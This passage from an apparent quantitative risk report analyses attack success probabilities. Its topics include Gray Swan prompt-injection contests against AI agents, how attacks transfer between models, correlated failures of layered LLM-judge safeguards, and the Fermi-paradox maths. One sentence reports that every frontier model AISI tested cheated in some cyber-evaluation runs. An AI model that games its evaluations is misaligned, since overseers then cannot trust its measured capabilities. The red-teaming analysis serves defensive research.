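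In other respects, the range result may be too low. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, argue that a benchmark score depends on the test protocol as well as the model, and that a fixed budget can understate what a model can do. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and expects a higher limit to improve its results.

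The token limit also affects what counts as one attempt. An attacker with a billion tokens could make ten attempts of the length AISI tested or one attempt ten times as long, and the repeated-attempt formula covers only the ten separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as software engineering. They didn't make this comparison for the cyber tasks, but their finding suggests that one longer attempt may sometimes use the tokens better.

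The model can also change between tests. The two Mythos Preview results on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 and 6 of 10, come from different checkpoints. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the disagreement about the model's abilities to confusion between its versions. With a uniform prior on each checkpoint's success rate, there is a 90% chance that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate. Pooling the results as 9 successes in 20 would give a rate that probably describes neither checkpoint.

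Some recorded successes may also be false. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, in between 7.8% (Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of test runs. Nothing suggests that the three completed runs in April involved cheating. But if one of them had, the result would be 2 in 10, and the predictive probability of at least one success in ten more attempts would be 87.6% instead of 94.5%.

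More runs on the same range wouldn't resolve these questions. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a real company's defences would stop every attempt, and that otherwise the range result applies unchanged. The chance of success within ten attempts is then about 47%. Thousands more runs could measure the success rate on the range precisely, but the 50% figure would still be a guess. The money would be better spent on ranges with working defences, which AISI says it plans to build.

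### A hundred billion attempts

When nobody can run even ten trials of an event, analysts often estimate p by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, each of which is uncertain. For example, the Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins.

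The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of a civilisation around each one seems to make others almost inevitable, yet astronomers have found none. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that it comes largely from using single numbers for factors that nobody knows well.

They illustrate this with a toy model. The probability that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 0.2. The galaxy has 100 billion stars. In this report's terms, p is that product, the attempt budget k is 10^11, and "eventual success" means that at least one star has a civilisation.

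The mean of each factor is 0.1, so the product of the means is 10^−9 and the expected number of civilisations is 100. Plugging 10^−9 into the formula gives the probability that all the stars fail:

(1−10^−9)^(10^11) ≈ e^−100 ≈ 3.7×10^−44.

When Sandberg and colleagues instead drew the nine factors at random many times and averaged the results, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The first figure follows from the line above, and integrating directly over the distribution of the product gives 21.4%, which agrees with the second.

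The mean is correct because the factors are independent. But several small factors together can make the product tiny. The product's median is about 9×10^−11, less than a tenth of the mean, and there is a 25% chance that the product is below 10^−11, in which case 100 billion stars would yield less than one civilisation on average.

The plug-in estimate of the chance that someone else exists is about 21 percentage points too high. The paradox is about the chance that nobody else exists, and the plug-in estimate of that is too low by a factor of almost 10^43.

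The paper's more realistic model uses the factors of the Drake equation, most of them with log-uniform distributions. It gives a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32, and a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Another estimate in the paper, based on resampling published guesses for each factor, puts that chance at about 30%.

In the realistic model, the result depends heavily on one prior. Sandberg and colleagues describe the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet with a log-normal distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. They set its median at one event per planet, which they consider high and therefore unfavourable to their argument. Most of the half below the median lies so far below it that the galaxy would be empty. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, there is a 41% chance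 that the expected number of civilisations is below one. Someone who thought chemistry narrowed the rate of life's origin to within a few orders of magnitude of that median would get a much lower probability.

Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much searches for aliens with no successes should change our estimates. If astronomers had studied 1,000 stars and found no civilisation, the mean estimate of the number in the galaxy would fall from 27 million to 2.5 million, because the failures are the strongest evidence against the highest rates. The chance that we are alone would rise only from 52% to 53%, because 1,000 failures would be almost certain whether the rate was one in a billion or one in 10^50. Evidence that covers far more of the galaxy has a much larger effect. If a long-lived civilisation would have spread across the Milky Way by now, the fact that none has reached us raises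 the chance that we are alone to 99.6%.

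## Attackers who choose their targets, and many attackers at once

Most of the calculations so far cover one attacker who aims every attempt at one target. Real attackers can look for an easier target, improve as they go, give up early or work at the same time as hundreds of others. Some of these behaviors make the plug-in estimate too low instead of too high.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

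The best public data on many attackers come from contests. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan invited the public to attack AI agents equipped with simulated tools, and paid $171,800 in prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly in every scenario.

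Gray Swan (2025) published the counts for each model, which add up to 62,137 successes in 1,797,957 attempts, a pooled rate of 3.46%. The rates for individual models range from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The paper's abstract reports that agents fail much faster, with nearly all of them failing in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. That figure comes from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which replays attacks that had already worked. In the contest itself, participants needed an average of about 29 attempts per success. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7% across all types of attack. This must have been calculated on a different basis, because it is almost twice the highest rate for any single model.

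Gray Swan has since held the contest regularly, limiting it to attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists one round in late 2025 and five in 2026, up to August, followed by a three-week challenge against agents in commercial use. In October, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported a new version of the contest site with $300,000 in prizes.

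*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest results from these later contests. In the round it covers, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The pooled rate is close to the first contest's, but this is probably a coincidence, since the models, scenarios and rules had all changed.

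### What 3% says about one attacker

Participants in the first contest made about 900 attempts each on average. If each attempt had a 3.46% chance of success, someone who made 900 attempts would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of never succeeding. But the pooled rate would also be 3.46% if one participant in 20 succeeded in 69% of attempts and the other 19 never did. A participant picked at random would then have a 5% chance of ever succeeding.

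The truth is somewhere between these extremes, and the published totals don't show where. The leaderboard does show that skill or effort varied a lot. The top ten participants, about 0.5% of the field, together had 8,955 different breaks, or 14% of all successes. Each of the top five had exactly 924, which is 21 times 44, so they had probably run out of combinations of model and scenario to break, although Gray Swan doesn't say so.

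The pooled rate also depends on when attackers stop. Suppose an attacker works on one target with p = 10% and another with p = 0.1%, and moves on from each after the first success. The attacker needs an average of 10 attempts on the first and 1,000 on the second, so the pooled rate is about 2 in 1,010, or 0.2%, while the mean of the two success rates is 5.05%. Participants who wanted prizes for many different breaks had a reason to move on after each success, which would give the hardest targets the most weight in the pooled rate.

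The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues count every chat with a model, but participants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit the chat for judging. They submitted 67,634 chats. The success rate is 3.2% per chat and 12.8% per submission, and only the per-chat rate matches an attack budget that counts every message sent.

### When the rate changes during a campaign

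Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts, one with a 50% chance of success and nine with no chance. The chance of eventual success is 50%, but putting the average rate of 5% into the repeated-attempt formula gives 40%.

The plug-in estimate errs in this direction whenever the rates differ between attempts and the attacker goes through all of them. Let the rates be p₁, p₂, …, p_k, with average p̄, and let the attempts be independent once the rates are given. The claim is that

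(1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p_k) ≤ (1−p̄)^k.

This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, applied to the failure probabilities. If any rate is 1, the left side is zero and the inequality holds because the right side can't be negative. Otherwise, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of ln(1−pᵢ) is at most ln(1−p̄), because the logarithm is concave. Multiplying both sides by k and exponentiating gives the result. For two attempts, the right side exceeds the left by exactly ((p₁−p₂)/2)², so the two sides are equal only when p₁ = p₂.

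So, by Jensen's inequality, the plug-in estimate of the chance that the attack fails is too low when all attempts share the same p and too high when p varies between attempts.

The possible understatement is also much smaller than the possible overstatement. The chance of at least one success can't exceed the sum of the attempts' success rates, kp̄. The plug-in estimate is too low by the largest factor when that sum is 1 because one attempt is certain to succeed and the others can't. The true chance is then 100%, while the plug-in estimate is at least 63.2% for any number of attempts. The estimate can therefore be too low by a factor of at most 1.58, whereas with a shared p it can be too high by a factor of nearly k.

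The contest data suggest that success rates change a lot within a campaign. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks. Those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model beat the same model again at least half the time, even though the rate over all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5%. An attacker who has found a working attack is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who is still looking. For several models, successes also began to accumulate faster partway through the contest, and the researchers think this may be because attackers had discovered an effective strategy. Zou and colleagues warn that OpenAI's o3 may have had an inflated success rate in the first contest because it joined late.

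Over the whole of the later round, however, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. Individual attackers' success rates may still have changed over time, because the total would look the same if some attackers improved while others joined or gave up.

If attackers learn, the proof holds only when pᵢ is the chance of success on attempt i given that every earlier attempt failed. An average from contest logs also includes repeats of attacks that had already worked. These repeats can push the plug-in estimate back above the true probability, as they may have done in the Shade tests.

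### Picking the weakest target

In the later round, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Suppose that they spread their attempts evenly over the scenarios, and that the 13 are equally vulnerable and the other 24 are immune. The 0.5% average then means a success rate of about 1.4% in each of the 13.

An attacker with 100 attempts now has at least three different chances of success:

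| What the attacker does with 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| Spends them all on one scenario assigned at random | 27% |
| Picks a new scenario at random for each attempt | 39% |
| Knows a vulnerable scenario and spends them all there | 76% |

The plug-in estimate is also 39%, because p is redrawn each time the attacker chooses a new scenario. This estimate is too high for the first attacker and about half the right figure for the third. The assumptions are rough. About 320 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 0.9%, so some of the 24 scenarios may be vulnerable too. But a more realistic spread of rates among the 13 would increase the advantage of knowing the weakest one.

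An attacker who doesn't know which target is weakest can still benefit from having several. Suppose an attacker needs to break only one of five targets, which have the success rates from the first example: 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.

| Total attempts | All on one random target | Split equally over the five | All on the weakest | Plug-in estimate at the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
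| 10 | 15.2% | 20.8% | 65.1% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 34.8% | 90.3% | 99.997% | 89.4% |
| 1,000 | 54.7% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

The estimate was far too high for a random target, but it is slightly too low for an attacker who splits the attempts across targets, as the inequality requires. At 100 attempts, an attacker who can try all five targets is nearly as likely to succeed as one who knows which one to attack.

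With the first contest's rates, picking the weakest model matters more than the Jensen gap. If each model had its measured rate in every scenario, at least one of ten attempts on a randomly assigned model would succeed 30.4% of the time. Using the mean of the 22 rates instead gives 31.0%. On the weakest model, the figure would be 48.9%. The contest hid the models' names, so participants couldn't easily choose the weakest, but an attacker deciding which company's agent to target sometimes can. The current range is wider. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 15 prompt-injection attacks compromised the most resistant model in Gray Swan's tracker 2.3% of the time and the least resistant 94.3% of the time.

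Success on one target can also raise the chance of success on the next. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. In Dziemian and colleagues' data, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Someone attacking many companies might therefore do best to start with a hard target, if they can practise on it privately.

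### Average over what is shared, multiply over what is redrawn

The same method works in all these cases. We first hold fixed everything that stays the same across attempts. Given those fixed values, we multiply the failure probabilities of the parts that vary independently. We then average the product over the possible values of what we held fixed.

For several attackers on one target, this gives

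chance that all fail = average over shared conditions of [F₁ × F₂ × … × F_m],

where F_j is the chance that attacker j fails on every attempt under those conditions. If attacker j has a personal success rate, F_j is itself an average of (1−p)^k over that attacker's possible rates.

Suppose 100 attackers make ten attempts each, and p follows the Beta(1,99) distribution, with a mean of 1%. If each attacker has their own p, the closed form gives each a 99/109 chance of failing all ten times. The chance that all 100 attackers fail is (99/109)^100, or about 1 in 15,000. If they all share one p, their attempts are equivalent to 1,000 attempts by a single attacker, and the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 11, as before.

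| What has its own p | At least one success | No success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each attempt | 99.996% | 1 in 23,000 |
| Each attacker | 99.99% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Each of five tools, with 20 attackers using each | 99.6% | 1 in 250 |
| Only the target, so all attackers share it | 91.0% | 1 in 11 |

The plug-in estimate, shown in the first row, is practically right if attackers' success rates vary independently. If all attackers share one rate, it understates the probability that every attacker fails by a factor of about 2,000.

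The expected number of successful attackers is 9.2 in both the second row and the last, but the actual number varies more when the attackers share a rate. With separate rates, it will usually be close to nine. With a shared rate, there is a 9% chance that nobody succeeds and an 11% chance that p is high enough for 20 or more to succeed on average. A defender who can cope with ten intruders but not with 30 needs to know which case applies.

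Success rates often depend on both a shared defence and each attacker's skill. A company may have a defence that stops either every attacker or none, while the attackers' skills vary. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the defence works, and that otherwise each attacker's success rate is drawn from Beta(1,89), which keeps the overall mean at 1%. The chance of at least one success is then 90.0%. Nearly all of the remaining 10% is the chance that the defence works, so doubling the number of attackers would barely change the result.

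It isn't always obvious how many attackers are independent. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which university researchers ran two automated tools against the same small model on 560 tasks. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but both tended to repeat a trick once it worked. When the researchers retrained the model on each collection and then tried new attacks, the version trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack in three of four tests. In one test, it was hijacked in 19 of 40 tasks at worst, compared with 11 for the other version. The tests were small, but they fit the researchers' suspicion that thousands of successes can be rewordings of a few attacks. A hundred people using such a tool would be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the second.

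The same thing happened with human attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting them as 63 separate discoveries would greatly exaggerate the number of different ways to attack successfully.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, argued that 6,000 failed prompt-injection attempts did not guarantee that someone with a more sophisticated approach would also fail. If every attacker has the same success rate p, 6,000 failures put a 95% upper limit of about 0.05% on p. If success rates differ between attackers, the limit applies only to the kind of people who tried. Suppose 600 people made ten attempts each, and one attacker in 1,000 has the skill to succeed almost every time. There is a 55% chance that none of the 600 had that skill, so the failures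 would be only weak evidence that such attackers don't exist.

### When nobody knows how many attempts there will be

The number of attempts is often as uncertain as the success rate, and using its average causes a similar error. For a fixed p, attempt k+1 adds p(1−p)^k to the chance of eventual success. Each attempt adds less than the one before, so the formula is concave in k as well as in p.

Suppose p is 1%, and half of all attackers try once while the other half try 199 times. The average budget is 100 attempts, for which the formula gives 63.4%. But the first group succeeds 1% of the time and the second 86.5% of the time, so the average is 43.7%. A smoother spread of budgets has a smaller effect. If every attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, which also gives an average planned budget of 100, the chance of success is 50.3%.

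Real budgets can be far more uneven than in either example. In the later contest, the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, or roughly 4,800 each. The other 414 averaged about 79. Suppose people with those budgets all attacked a target with p = 0.5%. The average budget of 585 attempts gives a plug-in estimate of 95%. Treating the two groups separately lowers the estimate to 40%, because almost everyone in the first group would succeed but only a third of the second group would. The true figure would be lower still, since budgets also varied within each group.

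This calculation assumes that persistent attackers are no better than the rest at any single attempt. That may be roughly true in the contest, where the top 50 also accounted for about 88% of successes. If the same people led in both attempts and successes, their success rate per attempt was close to everyone else's. In other settings, persistent attackers may also have more skill or money, which can make the estimate too low.

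Suppose half the attackers are persistent and make 199 attempts each, with p = 0.02% per attempt, while the other half try once and have no chance. The persistent attackers succeed 3.9% of the time, so the average across all attackers is 1.95%. The mean per-attempt success rate across attackers is 0.01% and the mean budget is 100 attempts, which gives a plug-in estimate of 1.0%, about half the true average.

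When success is rare, the chance of eventual success is close to k×p, and the average of a product is

average of kp = (average k)(average p) + Cov(k,p).

The covariance, Cov(k,p), is positive when attackers with larger budgets also have higher success rates. The plug-in estimate omits this term, which in the example is as large as the term the estimate keeps.

A pooled rate avoids most of this error because it weights attackers by how many attempts they make. The persistent half make 199 of every 200 attempts, so the pooled rate is 0.0199%, which gives an estimate of 1.97% over 100 attempts. But this works only because success is rare. If the persistent attackers had p = 2%, 98.2% of them would eventually succeed, and the true average across all attackers would be 49.1%. The mean rate per attacker would give an estimate of 63.4%, and the pooled rate would give 86.6%.

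## Two safeguards with the same unknown weakness

Nuclear plants often have two identical parts where one would be enough, so that a single failure does no harm. Suppose cooling water can flow through either of two valves, and each fails to open when needed with probability x. If the failures are independent, both valves fail with probability x².

But engineers don't know x exactly. They estimate it from the record of similar valves and use the same estimate for both, so if the true x is higher than they think, it is higher for both valves. The chance that both fail is then the average of x² over the possible values of x:

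average of x² = (mean of x)² + Var(x).

Squaring the mean leaves out the variance and underestimates the probability that both safeguards fail. Jensen's inequality explains this error too, but because x² is convex, the error has the opposite sign from the one in the repeated-attempt formula.

Nuclear engineers call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation. Apostolakis and Kaplan described it in *Pitfalls in risk calculations* (1981). Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (the NRC's NUREG-1855), work through an example with their data. The mean failure probability of a valve is 0.15%. Squaring it gives a 2.25 in a million chance that both valves fail, but the correct average is 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. Ignoring the correlation also understates the variance of the joint failure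 probability by a factor of about 51, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The error can remove a pair of parts from the analysis. A plant model contains so many combinations of failures that analysts usually discard those with an estimated frequency below some cut-off, such as one in a billion per year. A pair of similar parts may fall below the cut-off only because the calculation left out the variance.

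For a lognormal failure rate, the size of the error has a simple formula. If the logarithm of x has mean m and standard deviation σ, the average of x^n is e^(nm + n²σ²/2), so

average of x² / (mean of x)² = e^(2m + 2σ²) / e^(2m + σ²) = e^(σ²).

If the failure rate follows a lognormal distribution, the factor by which squaring its mean understates joint failure depends only on the spread, because the typical rate cancels out. The 95th percentile of the distribution is e^(1.645σ) times its median. If that ratio is 3, σ is 0.67 and the factor is 1.6. If the ratio is 10, σ is 1.40 and the factor is 7.1. With three identical safeguards, cubing the mean understates joint failure by a factor of e^(3σ²), which is 3.8 when the ratio is 3 and 357 when it is 10.

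The effect on a whole plant is usually much smaller. The Electric Power Research Institute's guide *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) puts it below 10% in several sample plant models. But the effect can be large for particular accidents, such as those that require several valves to rupture at once. An attack on two similar safeguards resembles those accidents because it succeeds only if the attacker gets past both.

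A common-cause failure is a different problem, in which one event, such as a power cut, disables both parts. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety at particle-physics experiments, gives the common cause its own probability. If two barriers each fail independently 1% of the time, and a common cause defeats both 0.1% of the time, the chance of joint failure is 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% from independent failures alone. The state-of-knowledge correlation arises when the same ignorance applies to both parts, even if nothing physical links them. Drouin and colleagues advise analysts to include both effects, because allowing for one doesn't account for the other.

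### Two safeguards and many attempts

AI developers also rely on several protections. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites Google DeepMind and OpenAI as appealing to "defence in depth", the idea that a system can stay safe even if some of its protections fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which is to multiply the layers' miss rates if the layers fail independently.

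Suppose an attacker must get past two safeguards of the same design on every attempt. Let q be the pass rate, the probability that one safeguard lets an attempt through. The analyst thinks the design is probably sound, with q = 0.1%, but sees a 10% chance of a flaw that raises q to 9.1%. The mean of q is 1%. For a given q, the safeguards fail independently of each other and from one attempt to the next, so the per-attempt success rate p is q².

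This makes p one in a million if the design is sound and 0.83% if it is flawed, which averages to 0.083%. Squaring the mean pass rate gives only 0.01%.

| Attempts | Plug-in estimate, using the squared mean (0.01%) | Plug-in estimate, using the average p (0.083%) | True average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.083% | 0.083% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.83% | 0.80% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 56.4% | 10.1% |
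| 10,000 | 63.2% | 99.97% | 10.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 100% | 18.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 66.9% |

Squaring the mean gives an estimate that is nearly six times too low at 100 attempts, about right at 1,000, and nearly six times too high at 10,000.

### Why the error changes sign

The analyst makes two mistakes that bias the estimate in opposite directions. Squaring the mean pass rate makes p too low. Using a single value of p then adds the Jensen gap, which makes eventual success look too likely.

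At 100 attempts, the correct average p would give 8.0%, and squaring the mean lowers this by 7.0 percentage points. Using one value of p adds 2.3 points, since the true average is 5.7%, so the estimate is 4.7 points too low. At 1,000 attempts, squaring the mean subtracts 46.8 points and using one value of p adds 46.3, so the two errors almost cancel. At 10,000, squaring the mean subtracts 36.8 points and using one value of p adds 89.1, so the estimate is 52 points too high.

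The course of the attack also explains the change of sign. The attacker needs about 120 attempts on average against a flawed design, and is almost certain to have succeeded by 1,000, but needs a million on average against a sound one. Between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, further attempts hardly help in either case, so the true average stays just above 10%, the chance that the design is flawed. The plug-in estimate is calculated as if every campaign needed 10,000 attempts on average, so it starts too low, keeps climbing, and overtakes the true average at about 1,060 attempts.

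The general rule comes from the curvature of the formula in terms of q. Write h(q) = 1−(1−q²)^k. Its second derivative is

h″(q) = 2k(1−q²)^(k−2) [1 − (2k−1)q²],

which is positive when q is below 1/√(2k−1) and negative above it. The formula is therefore convex for low pass rates, where squaring q matters most, and concave for high ones, where eventual success is already close to certain. The boundary falls as the attacker makes more attempts, from 7.1% at 100 attempts to 2.2% at 1,000 and 0.7% at 10,000.

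If all the possible pass rates were close to 1%, the plug-in estimate's error would change sign at about 5,000 attempts. It changes sign earlier in the example because the rates are far apart. Adding a third safeguard of the same design to the example would delay the change to about 105,000 attempts. An analyst therefore needs to know how many attempts the attacker can make to tell whether the estimate is cautious or optimistic.

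### What the two safeguards share

The error changes sign only because q is the same for both safeguards and for every attempt. Suppose instead that q takes a fresh value at each attempt but is still the same for both safeguards, perhaps because some requests are hard for any filter to recognise. Using the average p of 0.083% then gives the exact chance of success within 1,000 attempts, which is 56.4%, and squaring the mean pass rate understates the risk at every budget.

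If the two safeguards have different designs, each might have its own fixed pass rate, with an independent 10% chance of a flaw. Squaring the mean pass rate then gives the right chance of success for one attempt but overestimates the chance for more than one. The true chances of at least one success in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts are 0.7%, 2.6% and 12.6%.

Using different designs therefore cuts the risk to about an eighth at 100 attempts and a quarter at 1,000, but raises it slightly at 10,000. The chance that both designs are flawed falls from 10% to 1%, while the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 10% to 19%. If only one is flawed, an attacker with 1,000 attempts is unlikely to succeed, but one with 10,000 would succeed about 60% of the time.

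### Do real safeguards fail together?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. One was a set of fixed rules that match patterns in the text, and four were language models acting as judges. The test set included 560 actions that the safeguards were supposed to block.

The rules missed 13.4% of these actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the same calculation gives 1.1%, but 5.2% got past both.

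When an attacker has several attempts, whether the product rule's estimate is too high or too low again depends on what changes between them. If the attacker picked a new action at random from this set each time, at least one of 20 attempts would get past both judges 65% of the time, while the product rule predicts about 20%. If the attacker kept sending the same randomly chosen action, and the judges never changed their verdicts, the chance would stay at 5.2%. The product rule's estimate would then be too low for up to four attempts and too high for five or more.

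Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Yang found no advantage for mixed pairs when the records reliably showed which model gave each verdict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar, older finding by Knight and Leveson that programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

Yang's test detected no link between the rules and the judges, but that doesn't establish that they are independent. Independent safeguards can also be weak. The rules missed 53% of a group of cloud-computing actions that they weren't written for. The test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

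A formula in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, shows how little correlation it takes to cause a large error. If two safeguards have pass rates q₁ and q₂ on the same attempts, the chance that an attempt passes both is exactly

q₁q₂ + ρ√[q₁(1−q₁)q₂(1−q₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between passing one and passing the other. The two judges in Yang's test have a correlation of about 0.43, which raises their joint miss rate to 4.7 times the product. In the example with the possible design flaw, the correlation is only 0.07, yet the joint pass rate is 8.3 times the product. When safeguards rarely fail, the product is so small that even a weak correlation adds more than the product itself.

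Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around two small open models. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, estimates from testing safeguards one at a time were lower than the success rate measured against the whole set. The cause is less clear, because some requests are easier to get through than others, which makes any two safeguards appear to fail together. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62 in which requests succeeded, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Yang had the same difficulty and attributed between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to hard cases, depending on the method.

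Whatever causes the correlation, correcting the product for it fixes only the estimate for a single attempt. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed design for protecting government chatbots, includes an adjustment that runs from 0, for independent layers, to 1, for layers that together work no better than one. Setting it to 0.46 in the flawed-design example gives the right answer for one attempt. But putting the adjusted rate into the repeated-attempt formula gives 56% at 1,000 attempts, when the true average is 10.1%. The original estimate of 9.5% was closer because its two mistakes mostly cancelled out.

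### One probability or a distribution

The true average of 10.1% combines two situations. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 0.1% if the design is sound, but success is almost certain if it is flawed. Risk analysts disagree about whether to report the average or the two situations separately.

| Attempts | Single predictive probability | If the design is sound (90% likely) | If the design is flawed (10% likely) |
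| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.7% | 0.01% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 0.10% | 99.98% |
| 10,000 | 10.9% | 1.0% | practically 100% |

The argument for a single number is that people have to make decisions with it. Suppose a breach would cost a company $1 million and protection that rules it out costs $50,000. With 1,000 attempts, the expected loss is about $101,000, so the protection is worth buying. If the company cares only about expected cost, it would make the same choice for any other mixture of situations that averages a 10.1% chance of a breach.

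Drouin and colleagues note that the NRC expresses most of its acceptance guidelines as means, and they describe basing decisions on means as simple and consistent with classical decision-making. The mean also partly accounts for uncertainty, because a small chance of a very high failure rate raises it. In typical plant studies, it falls around the 70th to 80th percentile of the distribution.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argue for reporting the distribution. They reserve the word "frequency" for how often something would happen over many repetitions, and "probability" for a degree of belief. In the example, 0.1% and 99.98% are frequencies, while the 90% and 10% attached to them are probabilities. They show how to average the distribution into a single number and don't object to doing so, but they object that nobody can recover the distribution from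 that number, which they call "not a big enough concept" to communicate risk.

The lost information matters most when the company can still investigate. If it tested one of the safeguards with 50 attempts, a flawed safeguard would let at least one attempt through 99% of the time. If the safeguard blocked all 50, the chance of a flaw would drop from 10% to about 0.1%, and the predicted chance of a breach within 1,000 attempts from 10.1% to 0.2%. The test is cheap and could make the $50,000 protection unnecessary, but a report that gives only 10.1% offers no reason to run it, because the same figure could describe a risk that no test would reduce.

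The distribution also matters to anyone responsible for many systems. If 100 companies use the same pair of safeguards and each faces 1,000 attempts, the expected number of breaches is about ten. But the most likely outcome is no breaches, and there is a 10% chance that almost every company is breached.

A distribution can also mislead, especially if the analyst summarises it with a percentile. In the example, an analyst could truthfully report 90% confidence that the chance of a breach within 1,000 attempts is no higher than 0.1%. Kaplan and Garrick read their own risk curves in this form. But this statement leaves out the 10% chance that a breach is almost certain. That possibility accounts for nearly all of the expected loss, and the single number at least includes it.

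Much of the remaining disagreement is about the 10% chance of a flaw, which may be little more than a guess. If that chance were 5%, the predictive probability at 1,000 attempts would be 5.1% instead of 10.1%. Someone who sees the distribution knows which assumption to question. Supporters of the single number can reply that the company still has to choose a value before it can decide, and that the value is just as much a guess if the reader chooses it.

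The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a decision-maker can reduce the distribution to one figure, though they warn of the "great loss of information", and Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that a mean doesn't convey everything in a distribution. An analyst can report both the mean and the distribution, as in the table, with almost no extra work. Neither position supports the plug-in estimate, which gives 63% at 10,000 attempts. That is far from the average of 10.9%, and also far from the 1.0% for a sound design and the practically 100% for a flawed one.

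## How published AI risk models handle uncertain success rates

Published models of AI risk usually estimate expected harm, such as the average yearly loss from a type of cyberattack. An average success rate can be exactly right for that purpose. The plug-in error comes from using that average to estimate the chance of at least one success. Neither of the two models described in detail below has this error in its published results.

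### SaferAI's cyber models

In December 2025, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a method for estimating harm from AI misuse and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) calculates the success probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attempt, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there.

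*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) fits a Beta distribution to each expert's best guess and plausible range for each step. This distribution describes one expert's uncertainty about a single rate, not differences between targets. In each run, the simulation picks an expert at random, draws one value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. The success rate p therefore varies between runs but is the same for all attempts within a run. The paper reports the result as a distribution of expected annual losses in dollars.

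Taking all the values from one expert at a time gives a different result from averaging the experts first. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and one expert gives each step a 60% chance of success while another gives each step 90%. Under the first expert's estimates, 0.6% of attempts would succeed, and under the second's, 34.9% would, for an average of 17.7%. Averaging the experts first would give 75% per step and a success rate of 5.6%, which is too low by a factor of three.

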